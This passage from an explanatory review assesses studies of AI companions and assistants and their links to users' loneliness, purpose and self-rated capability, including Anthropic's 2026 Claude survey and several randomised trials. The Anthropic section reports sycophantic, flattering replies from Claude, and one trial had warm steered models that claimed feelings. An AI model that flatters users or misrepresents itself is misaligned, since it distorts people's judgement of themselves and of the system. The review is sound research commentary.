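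| Standardized coefficient | Intensity of use | Companionship, from users' own descriptions | Self-disclosure to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use predicting later use | .42 | .28 | .29 |
| Later use and later well-being | −.08 | −.06 | −.07 |
| Indirect association (the product of the two) | −.03 | −.02 | −.02 |
| Direct association of early use with later well-being | −.03 | −.03 | −.04 |

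The indirect associations were narrowly statistically significant, and the direct ones were not. An association of −.03 means that someone whose early use was one SD above average would score about 0.04 points lower on the seven-point scale a year later. That is well within the 0.10 SD margin suggested earlier for a negligible change. However, the confidence interval for the direct association for intensity ran from −.13 to .06, so a larger association remains possible. When the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, the indirect association for intensity doubled to −.06.

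Zhang and colleagues also tested whether time with other people explained the link. In the second round, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (−.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (.14). The product of the two is another indirect association, of about −.02. This pattern is consistent with companions displacing friends but doesn't establish it, because the second-round survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. If Ruth had a miserable month, she might see fewer friends, talk to her companion more and report lower well-being, without the companion having caused any of it.

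The researchers knew about this weakness and tried to check it by simulating each person's use at some point between the two surveys. They did this by blending the two measurements and adding noise. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the blend moved towards the earlier measurement. However, simulated values can't replace real measurements taken between the surveys, and the association would also weaken this way if people's current state of mind were affecting their current use.

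Lasting differences between users are a further concern, because the panel had only two rounds. For intensity, the direct and indirect associations add up to about −.06, which is smaller than the −.10 that lasting differences alone produced in the invented example above. Zhang and colleagues' displacement explanation remains plausible, but their results would look much the same if unhappier people were more likely to keep using companions. They also didn't ask about purpose in either round, so their results have no direct bearing on divergence.

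### Who came back

Only 37.1% of the first-round participants answered the second survey. Losing this many people makes a study less precise and can bias the results if those who leave differ from those who stay.

The odds of returning for the second round were about 27% lower for each additional SD of well-being in the first round, and about 37% lower for each additional SD of intensity of use, so the second round under-represented happy people and heavy users. Average well-being on the six items was 4.79 among the original 1,182 people and 4.40 among the 439 who returned. A rough calculation from the return rates suggests that about two-thirds of this gap arose because the returners were less happy to begin with. Measuring how well-being changed therefore requires comparing the 439 people's second answers with their own first answers.

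Most of the missing participants could no longer be reached. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. Of the about 478 who could still be reached, 439 (92%) answered. A panel that also collected email addresses, with consent, might therefore keep far more of its members.

To adjust for the losses, Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman. It has two steps. The researchers first estimate each person's chance of returning from their first-round answers. They then calculate a number called the inverse Mills ratio for everyone who did return, and include it in the main model. The ratio is

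λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the person's estimated chance of returning and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the same point. Someone with an 80% chance has a λ of 0.35, and someone with a 20% chance has a λ of 1.40.

A high λ therefore identifies people who returned although they were unlikely to. Something the researchers didn't measure, such as having a lot of free time, probably brought them back. If that factor is also related to well-being, λ will help predict well-being, and including λ in the model removes the resulting bias. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this bias, since λ's coefficients in their main well-being models were all within .01 of zero.

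The reassurance this offers depends on assumptions that the data can't fully test. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their well-being. Here the best candidate is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which predicted returning better than anything else. Each additional standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of returning. But people who do many paid surveys may be short of money or stuck at home, and either could affect their well-being. The method also assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't remove all the bias from unobserved factors.

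A simpler check is to ask how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose purpose had not changed among the 37% who returned. If it had fallen by just 0.16 SD among the other 63%, the average fall for the whole group would be 0.10 SD, and the claim of no meaningful change would be wrong. With so many people missing, a stable average among those who remain is weak evidence that purpose did not fall.

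### Two measures of loneliness

The panel study in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Each survey asked about the previous four months. Of the participants, 979 answered all four surveys and 466 answered three, so about two-thirds answered the minimum of three needed to distinguish lasting differences between people from changes within a person. Only 26% to 30% used chatbots socially in any given round, which left a large group who did not.

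The results differed between the two measures of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, feeling more isolated predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more use predicted greater isolation after that. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

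One explanation is that the broader measure changes too slowly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes social connection as the more stable trait, and in it Dunn says she would not expect chatbot use to change people's whole self-image. This is plausible, but Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, so the measure can change. If chatbots also reduce connection, the effect is probably smaller than that of a breakup.

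The contrast may also be weaker than it looks. One significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two effects differ, and testing that would require modelling both outcomes together. A single question is noisier than a longer scale. Noise usually hides effects, but it can create a false one if an analysis doesn't account for lasting differences between people, because a noisy first score is a poorer measure of a person's usual level. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

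The same disagreement could arise with purpose, because answers about life in general probably change more slowly than answers about the past two weeks. A panel should include both kinds of question, and the researchers should decide in advance which one will test their main hypothesis. If only the recent scores fall, later rounds can help show whether this was a temporary slump, which should pass, or a real erosion of purpose, which should eventually lower the general score too.

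There is less evidence about AI assistants than about companions. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, including conversation and translation. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier and to have lower well-being. This indirect link, through loneliness, did not appear over the six months. But using ChatGPT for programming was associated with a decline in well-being over time that loneliness did not explain.

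That result is interesting because programming is closer to Ruth's work than companionship is, but it could be due to chance. If none of the seven uses had any effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. The effect is worth testing in another panel, this time with questions about purpose and competence.

### What national surveys could add

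A large national panel could answer these questions more convincingly than studies that recruit users one app at a time. It would include people who have never used AI, and it could record people's sense of purpose before they start using it. No existing panel appears to repeatedly measure both AI use and purpose in the same people, but some surveys come close.

Britain's Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), asks people how satisfied they are with life and whether the things they do are worthwhile. ONS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) awareness, use and impact, Great Britain* draws on the same survey. If the same respondents answered the wellbeing and AI questions, researchers could already check whether heavier AI users find their activities less worthwhile than equally satisfied people who use AI less.

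The published ONS figures give the share of adults holding each view at each date, so they can't be used to track how individuals changed. Between November 2023 and June 2026, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them fell from 47% to 37%. The share who agreed hardly changed, from 38% to 36%, while the share who disagreed rose. Undecided people may have turned against AI, but the totals would be the same if many of them had come to favour it while a similar number of its supporters had turned against it. A fall in the average "worthwhile" score would be ambiguous in the same way.

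The Global Flourishing Study has the opposite strengths. It is following more than 200,000 people in 22 countries for five years, and the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard lists meaning among the subjects it covers, but it does not appear to include questions about AI use. The MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) covers AI use and includes Harvard's index of flourishing. Poonsiriwong's project description also lists purpose and agency among its subjects. But this was a pilot survey of 1,025 Americans and did not follow them over time. In it, 79% said that AI had a positive overall influence on their lives, as Ruth very likely would, and about 4% said it had a negative one.

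The cheapest improvement would be to add a few questions about AI use to a panel survey that already measures purpose or worthwhileness. Some participants will start using an assistant or companion between rounds. Researchers could then compare their scores before and after with those of similar participants who had not yet started, and see whether satisfaction and purpose changed together.

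## A worked case: Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, ran the study whose results look most like divergence. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Their average rating of their own capability fell, while their life satisfaction did not change significantly. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) emphasises a different finding, that well-being tended to be more closely associated with how people approached AI than with how much they used Claude. The fall in self-rated capability is consistent with an early loss of competence, but also with several harmless explanations.

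### What Anthropic asked

Anthropic measured life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on a Chinese business site. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) adds that the framework came from self-determination theory. Capability roughly matches what the theory calls competence, and relationships roughly match relatedness. Self-knowledge overlaps with autonomy, since one of its statements is about relying on one's own judgement in decisions. None of the four measures covers purpose or meaning, so Ruth could have completed the survey without revealing that she no longer knows what her reports are for.

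The capability score can fall even when users remain just as capable. 虎嗅网 lists four statements. In March, 92% of participants agreed that they were building new skills and knowledge, 88% that they could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier, 79% that they were confident in the quality of their work, and 79% that they worked well with others. The first two statements are about growth, which can stop without any loss of ability. Suppose a programmer became much more productive in the summer of 2025, when she started using a coding agent, and has stayed at that level since. In March 2026 she could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier. By September her score would fall, because she would be comparing herself with a time when she already had the agent.

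Anthropic wrote its own questions, and 凤凰网 reports alphas of .60 to .69 for them, so at least three-tenths of the variation in each score is noise. The public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem told Al Jazeera that using validated measures would have been "fairly easy" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). He has a point, since the four competence items of the need-satisfaction scale would have taken no longer to answer than Anthropic's questions.

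Anthropic also measured what it calls intentionality, meaning whether people use AI deliberately and can control their use. In March, 86% of respondents said that using AI was a considered choice, and 76% said they controlled how often and how much they used it. However, 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit.

The researchers then compared participants' survey answers with 28 days of usage logs and had an AI interview participants about particular themes, including capability (535 people) and relationships (578). Anthropic had already used AI-led interviews on a much larger scale for *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

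### What changed between March and September

The table gives the main results for the four measures. The correlations come from the March survey.

| Measure | Positive in March | Change by September | Correlation with deliberate use | After correction for rating style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | Not significant | .17 | Weaker |
| Capability | 92% | From 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 | .21 | Weaker |
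| Self-knowledge | 85% | Not significant | .36 | Still fairly clear |
| Relationships | 60% | Not significant | .29 | Still fairly clear |

Agreement with the statement about building new skills and knowledge fell most, by 0.12 points. If the capability score is a plain average of the four statements, agreement with the other three fell by about 0.08 points on average, so the decline was fairly general. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were progressing more slowly than before. That would explain lower agreement with the two statements about growth, but not a fall in people's confidence in their work.

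The steepest fall, 0.27 points, was among people aged 18 to 24. 凤凰网 reports this figure for the single statement about new skills, while 虎嗅网 and Faisal report it for capability as a whole. All three describe it as three times the overall fall, which fits the capability score (an overall fall of 0.09) but not the single statement (0.12). According to 凤凰网, scores also fell among people aged 25 to 34, stayed about level among those aged 35 to 54, and rose slightly among older users.

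If capability scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, which is a guess, the fall of 0.09 points would be 0.15 standard deviations, and the fall among the youngest users would be 0.45. A fall of 0.15 is small, but one of 0.45 would matter to anyone running a university.

It is less certain that satisfaction held steady. If scores correlated .5 between rounds, the average change among 624 people would have a margin of error of about 0.08 SD. Life satisfaction would then pass an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.10 SD only if its average had moved by less than about 0.03 SD. Claiming that the two diverged also requires a direct test of whether capability fell more than satisfaction did. If four independent outcomes were tested and none had really changed, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

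Two of the statements about deliberate use may be more informative about self-direction. Agreement fell significantly with the statements that using AI was a considered choice and that people could control their use, although the overall score for deliberate use did not change significantly. Both statements are close to what Deci and Ryan mean by autonomy, but they concern only AI. Participants were about as likely in September as in March to say that they relied on their own judgement when making decisions, which is some evidence against a wider loss of autonomy.

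### Deliberate use and amount of use

Deliberate use correlated with self-knowledge at .36, which means the two shared 13% of their variation, while deliberate use and life satisfaction shared only 3%. When the researchers corrected for people who rate everything high, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened most, leaving mainly the links with self-knowledge and relationships.

Part of the link with self-knowledge may come from the questions themselves, because someone who says she knows her own mind will probably also say that she uses AI by choice. Average scores for deliberate use rose with age, from 3.54 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over, and 凤凰网 reports that the youngest group also scored lowest on all four well-being measures. These age differences would make deliberate use and well-being correlate somewhat even if neither affected the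 other. Comparing people of the same age would remove this problem.

In most of Anthropic's own explanations, well-being affects how people use AI, rather than the reverse. People who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and people who feel disconnected from others may open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend. If so, teaching people to use AI more deliberately might do little to improve their relationships.

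How much people used Claude.ai, the ordinary chat product, had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. 虎嗅网 lists the usage data as active time, active days, number of conversations and how long people had been users. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower either, but 1% of the sample is only about 22 people. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a weak positive correlation with life satisfaction and capability. Anthropic notes that income could explain this, since better-paid people may both use Claude Code more and be more satisfied with their lives.

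These results count against the simplest version of the lost-practice hypothesis, in which more hours of AI use mean less competence. They are less informative about the effects of what people handed over. People who rated their capability higher tended to use Claude more for work, and to delegate tasks to it outright more often than they worked through them with it. If delegation made people feel less competent, one would expect the opposite, though confident people may simply delegate more. The logs also cover only Claude, so someone who uses Claude for ten minutes a day and another company's assistant for three hours would count as a light user.

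Differences were larger between people with different attitudes to AI. Some interviewees felt that it extended what they could do. Others accepted it reluctantly because they saw no alternative, like the programmer who missed writing code by hand but felt there was no way back. Anthropic calls this resignation, and 凤凰网 reports that the most resigned people scored nearly one point lower on life satisfaction and 1.05 points lower on relationships, out of five. A generally gloomy outlook could explain much of this gap. These people are not examples of divergence, because an ordinary satisfaction survey would already identify them.

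The interviews about relationships are relevant to the idea that other people may come to need an AI user less. 虎嗅网 reports that 48% of interviewees saw no change in their relationships, 7% had begun asking AI for help they would once have asked of other people, and 13% said AI had improved how others saw them or let them do more for others. These accounts come from people who use AI, and someone whose colleague has stopped asking for advice might describe the change differently.

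### Lost skills and unchanged ratings

In the interviews about capability, 535 people described 1,221 changes in particular skills. Of these people, 80% named at least one skill they had improved or acquired, 29% had handed a skill over to AI, and 15% said a skill had decayed. The decayed skills included programming, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory. Reports of decay also differed widely by age, with 25% of 18- to 24-year-olds mentioning a decayed skill, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

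Some people gained a skill that others were losing. Writing code line by line came up 125 times. In 31% of these cases it was a new skill, in 32% the person had handed it over to AI, and in 17% the skill was decaying. Anthropic suggests that beginners had gained access to programming while experienced programmers had stopped practising it.

Many of the gains also depended on AI, including 69% of the descriptions of new skills and 39% of the descriptions of improvements to existing ones. If Ruth used an assistant to build a small app for logging repairs, she would count as having acquired a skill, but she might be unable to fix the app without the assistant.

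People who had gained skills rated their overall capability higher, but those who had handed skills over or let them decay did not rate theirs significantly lower. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. Ruth might do the same when she rates her competence.

There are other possible explanations. The four capability statements do not mention working without AI, so people whose unaided skills had declined could still accurately agree with all of them. Gains in one skill may also have offset losses in another. Finally, the comparison was imprecise. About 80 people mentioned a decayed skill, and comparing them with the 455 others would give a margin of error of roughly 0.24 SD for the difference in average self-rated capability. Those who mentioned a decayed skill could therefore have rated themselves a fifth of an SD lower without the result being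 significant.

凤凰网 reports that people who described a decayed skill scored lower on the quality of their relationships, how well they knew their own minds and how deliberately they used AI. It presents this as a decline in their lives, but a difference between groups doesn't show that anyone's life got worse, since people with poorer relationships may have started out that way.

Self-reported capability is therefore a poor detector of lost skill. The September result, a fall of 0.09 points, could understate real losses. But if people can lose a skill without rating themselves lower, a lower rating is also weak evidence of lost skill. Users' judgements of the product have a similar weakness. In a separate study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic found that users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably.

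### Did AI cause the fall?

Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so the survey can't show whether competence itself declined. *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability* (Turner, 2026) describes an MIT experiment in which people who had written with a language model performed worse once they no longer had it. A longer version of the survey could give a random sample of Claude users the same kind of unaided task in March and September, perhaps fixing a short program or summarising an article from memory.

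Even a fall in test scores would not show that AI was responsible, because Anthropic had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude. Everyone's confidence might have declined over those six months. September is also when many young people start a course or a new job, and newcomers may well feel less capable. That could explain the steep fall among the youngest users, but it fits the result for the statement about new skills less well, since people who have just started a course would normally say they are learning more. Surveying non-users of the same ages in the same months would address both concerns, and a third round the following March would show whether the young users' scores recovered. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic plans to follow young people beyond its own customers.

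Random assignment would also account for unmeasured differences between users and non-users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Adding Anthropic's capability questions to such a trial could show how much of people's confidence depends on having an assistant available, though two weeks would probably be too short for a neglected skill to recover.

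Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall. If anything, people who used Claude more by September rated their capability slightly higher, according to 凤凰网. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI, but it is weaker than it sounds because the change between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. If the capability scale has a reliability of .65 and its scores correlate .5 between rounds, the reliability of the change is only (.65 − .50) ÷ (1 − .50), or .30. A true correlation of −.15 between change in use and change in capability would then appear as about −.08, and a study of 624 people would have only an even chance of detecting it. If a longer scale had a reliability of .90 and its scores correlated .6 between rounds, the same link would appear as −.13, which the study would very probably detect.

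Measuring hours of use would also miss the change if someone kept using Claude for an hour a day but switched from asking it to check her drafts to asking it to write them. The researchers already classify conversations by task, so they could test whether capability falls among people who start handing over work they used to do themselves.

Claude's replies became less sycophantic between the two rounds. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained markedly sycophantic replies, meaning replies that flatter or agree too readily. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%, a drop that 虎嗅网 says Anthropic attributes partly to its own work on the problem. If flattery had made some users overrate their abilities, less of it could lower their capability scores without any loss of ability. This is speculative, and the effect would have to be small because most conversations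 contained no such flattery even in spring. Anthropic could check whether capability scores fell more among people who had received more sycophantic replies in March.

Only 28% of the March participants answered again. Their capability fell by an average of 0.09 points, but the average for the whole original group would be unchanged if capability had risen by just 0.04 points among everyone else. The fall across the whole group could equally have been larger. Anthropic recruited active, paying users, and someone who felt that Claude was making her less capable might have cancelled her subscription and ignored the second survey. It would help to pay people to answer, follow those who cancel, and start with people who have only just signed up.

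Finally, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, and it designed the questions, held the logs and analysed the answers. An AI conducted the interviews, and Claude rated 80% of interviewees as having a positive attitude to AI. People may be politer about AI when they are talking to one. Faisal reports that Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but thought the findings on time spent matched his own observations. Anthropic did publish some unflattering results, including the fall among young users and the sycophancy towards women, but readers can't know which questions it chose not to ask.

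Independent researchers could settle much of this by writing the questions and publishing their analysis plan before the first round. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial precedent, a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and analyzed data that Anthropic collected for them. The same arrangement would work for a well-being panel if participants agreed to let outsiders link their answers to summaries of their use. An outside group could then add the purpose questions that Anthropic left out.

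## Trials that give people an AI

Anthropic's survey could not show whether Claude caused the fall in users' self-rated capability, because the users chose how to use it. In a randomised trial, researchers instead decide at random who gets an AI companion, so lonely people, busy people and people about to change jobs end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from what the researchers gave the two groups.

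The comparison group therefore matters as much as the AI. Suppose a trial gave Ruth her companion, and a month later she felt better than the people in the comparison group.

| What the other group got | What the difference would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole package helped | Whether the AI mattered, or only the daily routine and the attention |
| A diary | The companion added something to putting the day into words | Whether any reply would have done as well |
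| A stranger to text | The companion did better than a new human contact | Whether either was better than nothing |
| A cooler chatbot | The companion's warmth helped | Whether chatbots help or harm people at all |

### One chatbot, two comparisons

The University of British Columbia trial shows why the choice of comparison group matters. For two weeks, 296 first-term students either texted another new student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The journal group was the control (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal for loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with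 it than after journaling.

With about 99 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.3 SD between Sam and the journal. The peer also differed from Sam in ways other than being human. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Li's explanation relates to the idea that people need to be needed. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li told the university's news site that giving support as well as receiving it "makes us feel we matter". Researchers could test this directly by giving all three groups a scale that measures how much they feel they matter.

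When participants are questioned also matters. De Freitas reports that in his team's experiments, a single session with a companion relieved momentary loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Sam had no advantage over journaling after two weeks.

Two longer trials also reached different results with different comparisons. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people chat with the companion Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to De Freitas, the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games proved more habit-forming. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave students at three American institutions a well-being app with a chatbot coach for six weeks. Compared with students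 who didn't get the app, they reported better emotional and general well-being. The app may simply be better for people than Replika, but it also had an easier comparison to beat. It led students through short well-being exercises, which might have helped without any AI. (De Freitas, whose review reports these results, is one of the trial's authors.)

### Month-long trials of chatbots

The best-known trial was part of a joint MIT Media Lab and OpenAI project that also analysed ChatGPT conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours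 over the 28 days.

Loneliness fell slightly across the groups, and so did time spent with other people. But every group had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, also reported that people using either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The change may be partly due to a weakness in the first analysis, which adjusted for daily minutes of use even though the assigned condition affected them. Use rose from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. The adjustment therefore compared unusually keen texters, who used the chatbot for six minutes, with typical users of the engaging voice,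 which undid some of the randomisation.

Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including more loneliness. Participants chose how long to continue after the required five minutes, so this result isn't randomised. Their average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose partner left in the second week might well chat more and be lonelier by the fourth. To test the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts, such as five or thirty minutes a day.

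The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run two larger trials. The first, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had 2,028 British adults chat with one of five versions of the same model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers added a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, to make the model warmer or colder by a controlled amount. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user.

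At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, slightly faster with the warm versions, and people who had used those versions were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Liking for the product and attachment to it had diverged, so continued use can be a poor sign of satisfaction.

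Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret, because about a quarter of people would fall into that category by chance if their trends in wanting and liking were unrelated noise. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the AI rather than a cold one, about one additional person fell into the category (one-sided p = .025).

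Warmth made almost no difference to emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD, well within the ±0.10 SD margin for a negligible effect). People assigned to personal topics had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people assigned to British politics. To find out whether this was harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Those who discussed personal matters were no worse off than this group, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal-topics group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, but they hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies. They measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact, but not purpose.

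*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's other trial, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also been given advice. Even among people with very serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. People can follow advice and still act autonomously if they have weighed it and made it their own, so researchers studying self-direction should ask participants whether they still stand behind the decision.

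Discussing a problem lowered well-being by 0.09 relative to discussing hobbies, but by the follow-up the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). If these are SD units, the two conversations had practically the same lasting effect. It is unknown whether either was better than no conversation. People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being, but they had chosen to follow it, and people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

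Luettgau and colleagues may already have data on whether life satisfaction and worthwhileness diverge. They merged ten scales into one well-being score, and one of the ten was a set of ONS questions. If these included the standard items on both, analysing the two answers separately would take very little work.

### Letting an AI write one's goals

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens to people's goals when an AI writes them. They recruited 470 American adults who had made no New Year's resolutions for 2026 and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own, following the SMART criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). For each person in the other half, GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on their text, and the person retyped them word for word so that both groups did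 some typing.

| Outcome | Own goals | AI's goals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality by the SMART criteria (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 SD, favouring the AI |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 SD |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 SD |
| Importance (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 SD |
| Confidence of achieving the goal (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 SD |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% | 26 percentage points |

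These are very large effects. The importance item, "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want", is close to what Deci and Ryan mean by autonomy. People also didn't come to feel that the AI's goals were more their own with time. Two weeks later, the 163 who returned from that group gave an average ownership rating of 4.23, almost the same as at the start. If Ruth asked her assistant for something to work towards, she could receive an excellent five-year plan and never feel that it was hers.

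However, the comparison is limited evidence about AI. The questions about the past year didn't ask about goals, so GPT-5.2 had to suggest goals without being told what people wanted, and people could neither edit nor reject its suggestions. A friend given the same 100 words might have done no better. The trial had no group whose goals came from another person, so it shows the drawbacks of receiving ready-made goals, whoever writes them. People who wrote their own goals could also choose something they had already begun, which would make it easier to report some action within two weeks.

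Chi and colleagues argue that the loss of ownership explains the other losses. In their analysis, it accounts for nearly all of the difference in commitment and importance. But participants answered these questions in one sitting, and "I feel like these are my goals" means much the same as "this goal reflects what I truly want". The evidence from behaviour is more useful because people rated their ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action, though with a wide margin of error. However, the researchers did not assign ownership at random, and a goal that suits someone's circumstances may both feel more like her own and be easier to act on.

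The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help. Chi and colleagues recommend that an AI help such users put their own goals into words, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They cite one trial in which a chatbot helped people formulate better goals but didn't make them more committed to those goals. In another trial they cite, people with an AI coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no support, but not more than people who used a written questionnaire.

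### Raising meaning, lowering motivation

Some AI conversations raise how much meaning people report in their lives. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues assigned 2,922 people to one of four guided chatbots or to a control chatbot. The first guided chatbot asked people to savour a good experience, the second had them express gratitude to a friend or relative, and the third asked what gives their lives meaning. The fourth helped them retell their lives as a "hero's journey", a story of challenges, strengths and next steps.

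All four improved mood, meaning in life and life satisfaction, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood, compared with the control. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the novelty of doing so can't explain the gains. But Schöne and colleagues describe the increases as short-term, and their results don't establish a lasting change in sense of purpose.

They also don't show purpose and satisfaction changing in different directions, since everything improved together. Better mood may have produced part of the rise in meaning, as it did when students in King and colleagues' study read a happy story. Comparing the savouring chatbot with the one about meaning would help to settle this, because mood would be the likelier explanation if savouring a pleasant memory raised meaning just as much. People who have just described what matters to them will also have it in mind when they answer questions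 about meaning, so asking again a month later would show whether the conversation had changed more than that day's answers.

Schöne and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to all emotional support from AI. Ruth's companion talks with her about her day, and an hour of that may not increase her sense of meaning, even if a structured exercise would.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on work. In four online experiments, 3,562 people did a task such as drafting an email or a performance review, with or without generative AI, and then did a different task alone. The AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. People who had used it also became less intrinsically motivated, meaning less inclined to do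 the task for its own sake.

*Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (2025), the research team's article for managers, reports that motivation fell by 11% on average and boredom rose by 20%. People who had worked without AI throughout stayed about level. These percentages depend on the starting scores. On a seven-point scale, for example, a fall in motivation from 5.0 to 4.45 would be 11%, while a smaller change, a rise in boredom from 2.0 to 2.4, would be 20%.

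The second task may have seemed dull only because the first had been so easy. If so, the effect might be gone by the next morning. It could also recur every time someone like Ruth switches from a task the assistant does to one it can't, which in many jobs would be several times a day. A longer version of the experiment could have people alternate between the two kinds of task for a month and measure their motivation on days when they don't use AI.

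Participants felt less in control while they worked with the AI. When they then worked alone, their sense of control recovered but their motivation dropped. Giving people back control of a task may therefore not be enough to make them want to do it.

Wu and colleagues compared AI help with no help, so help from a capable coworker might have had the same effect. Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) have registered a trial, *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, that addresses this. They are assigning people to design a book cover with either ChatGPT or another participant, and will compare the groups' intrinsic motivation. The trial is planned to end in January 2029.

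### Who leads the work

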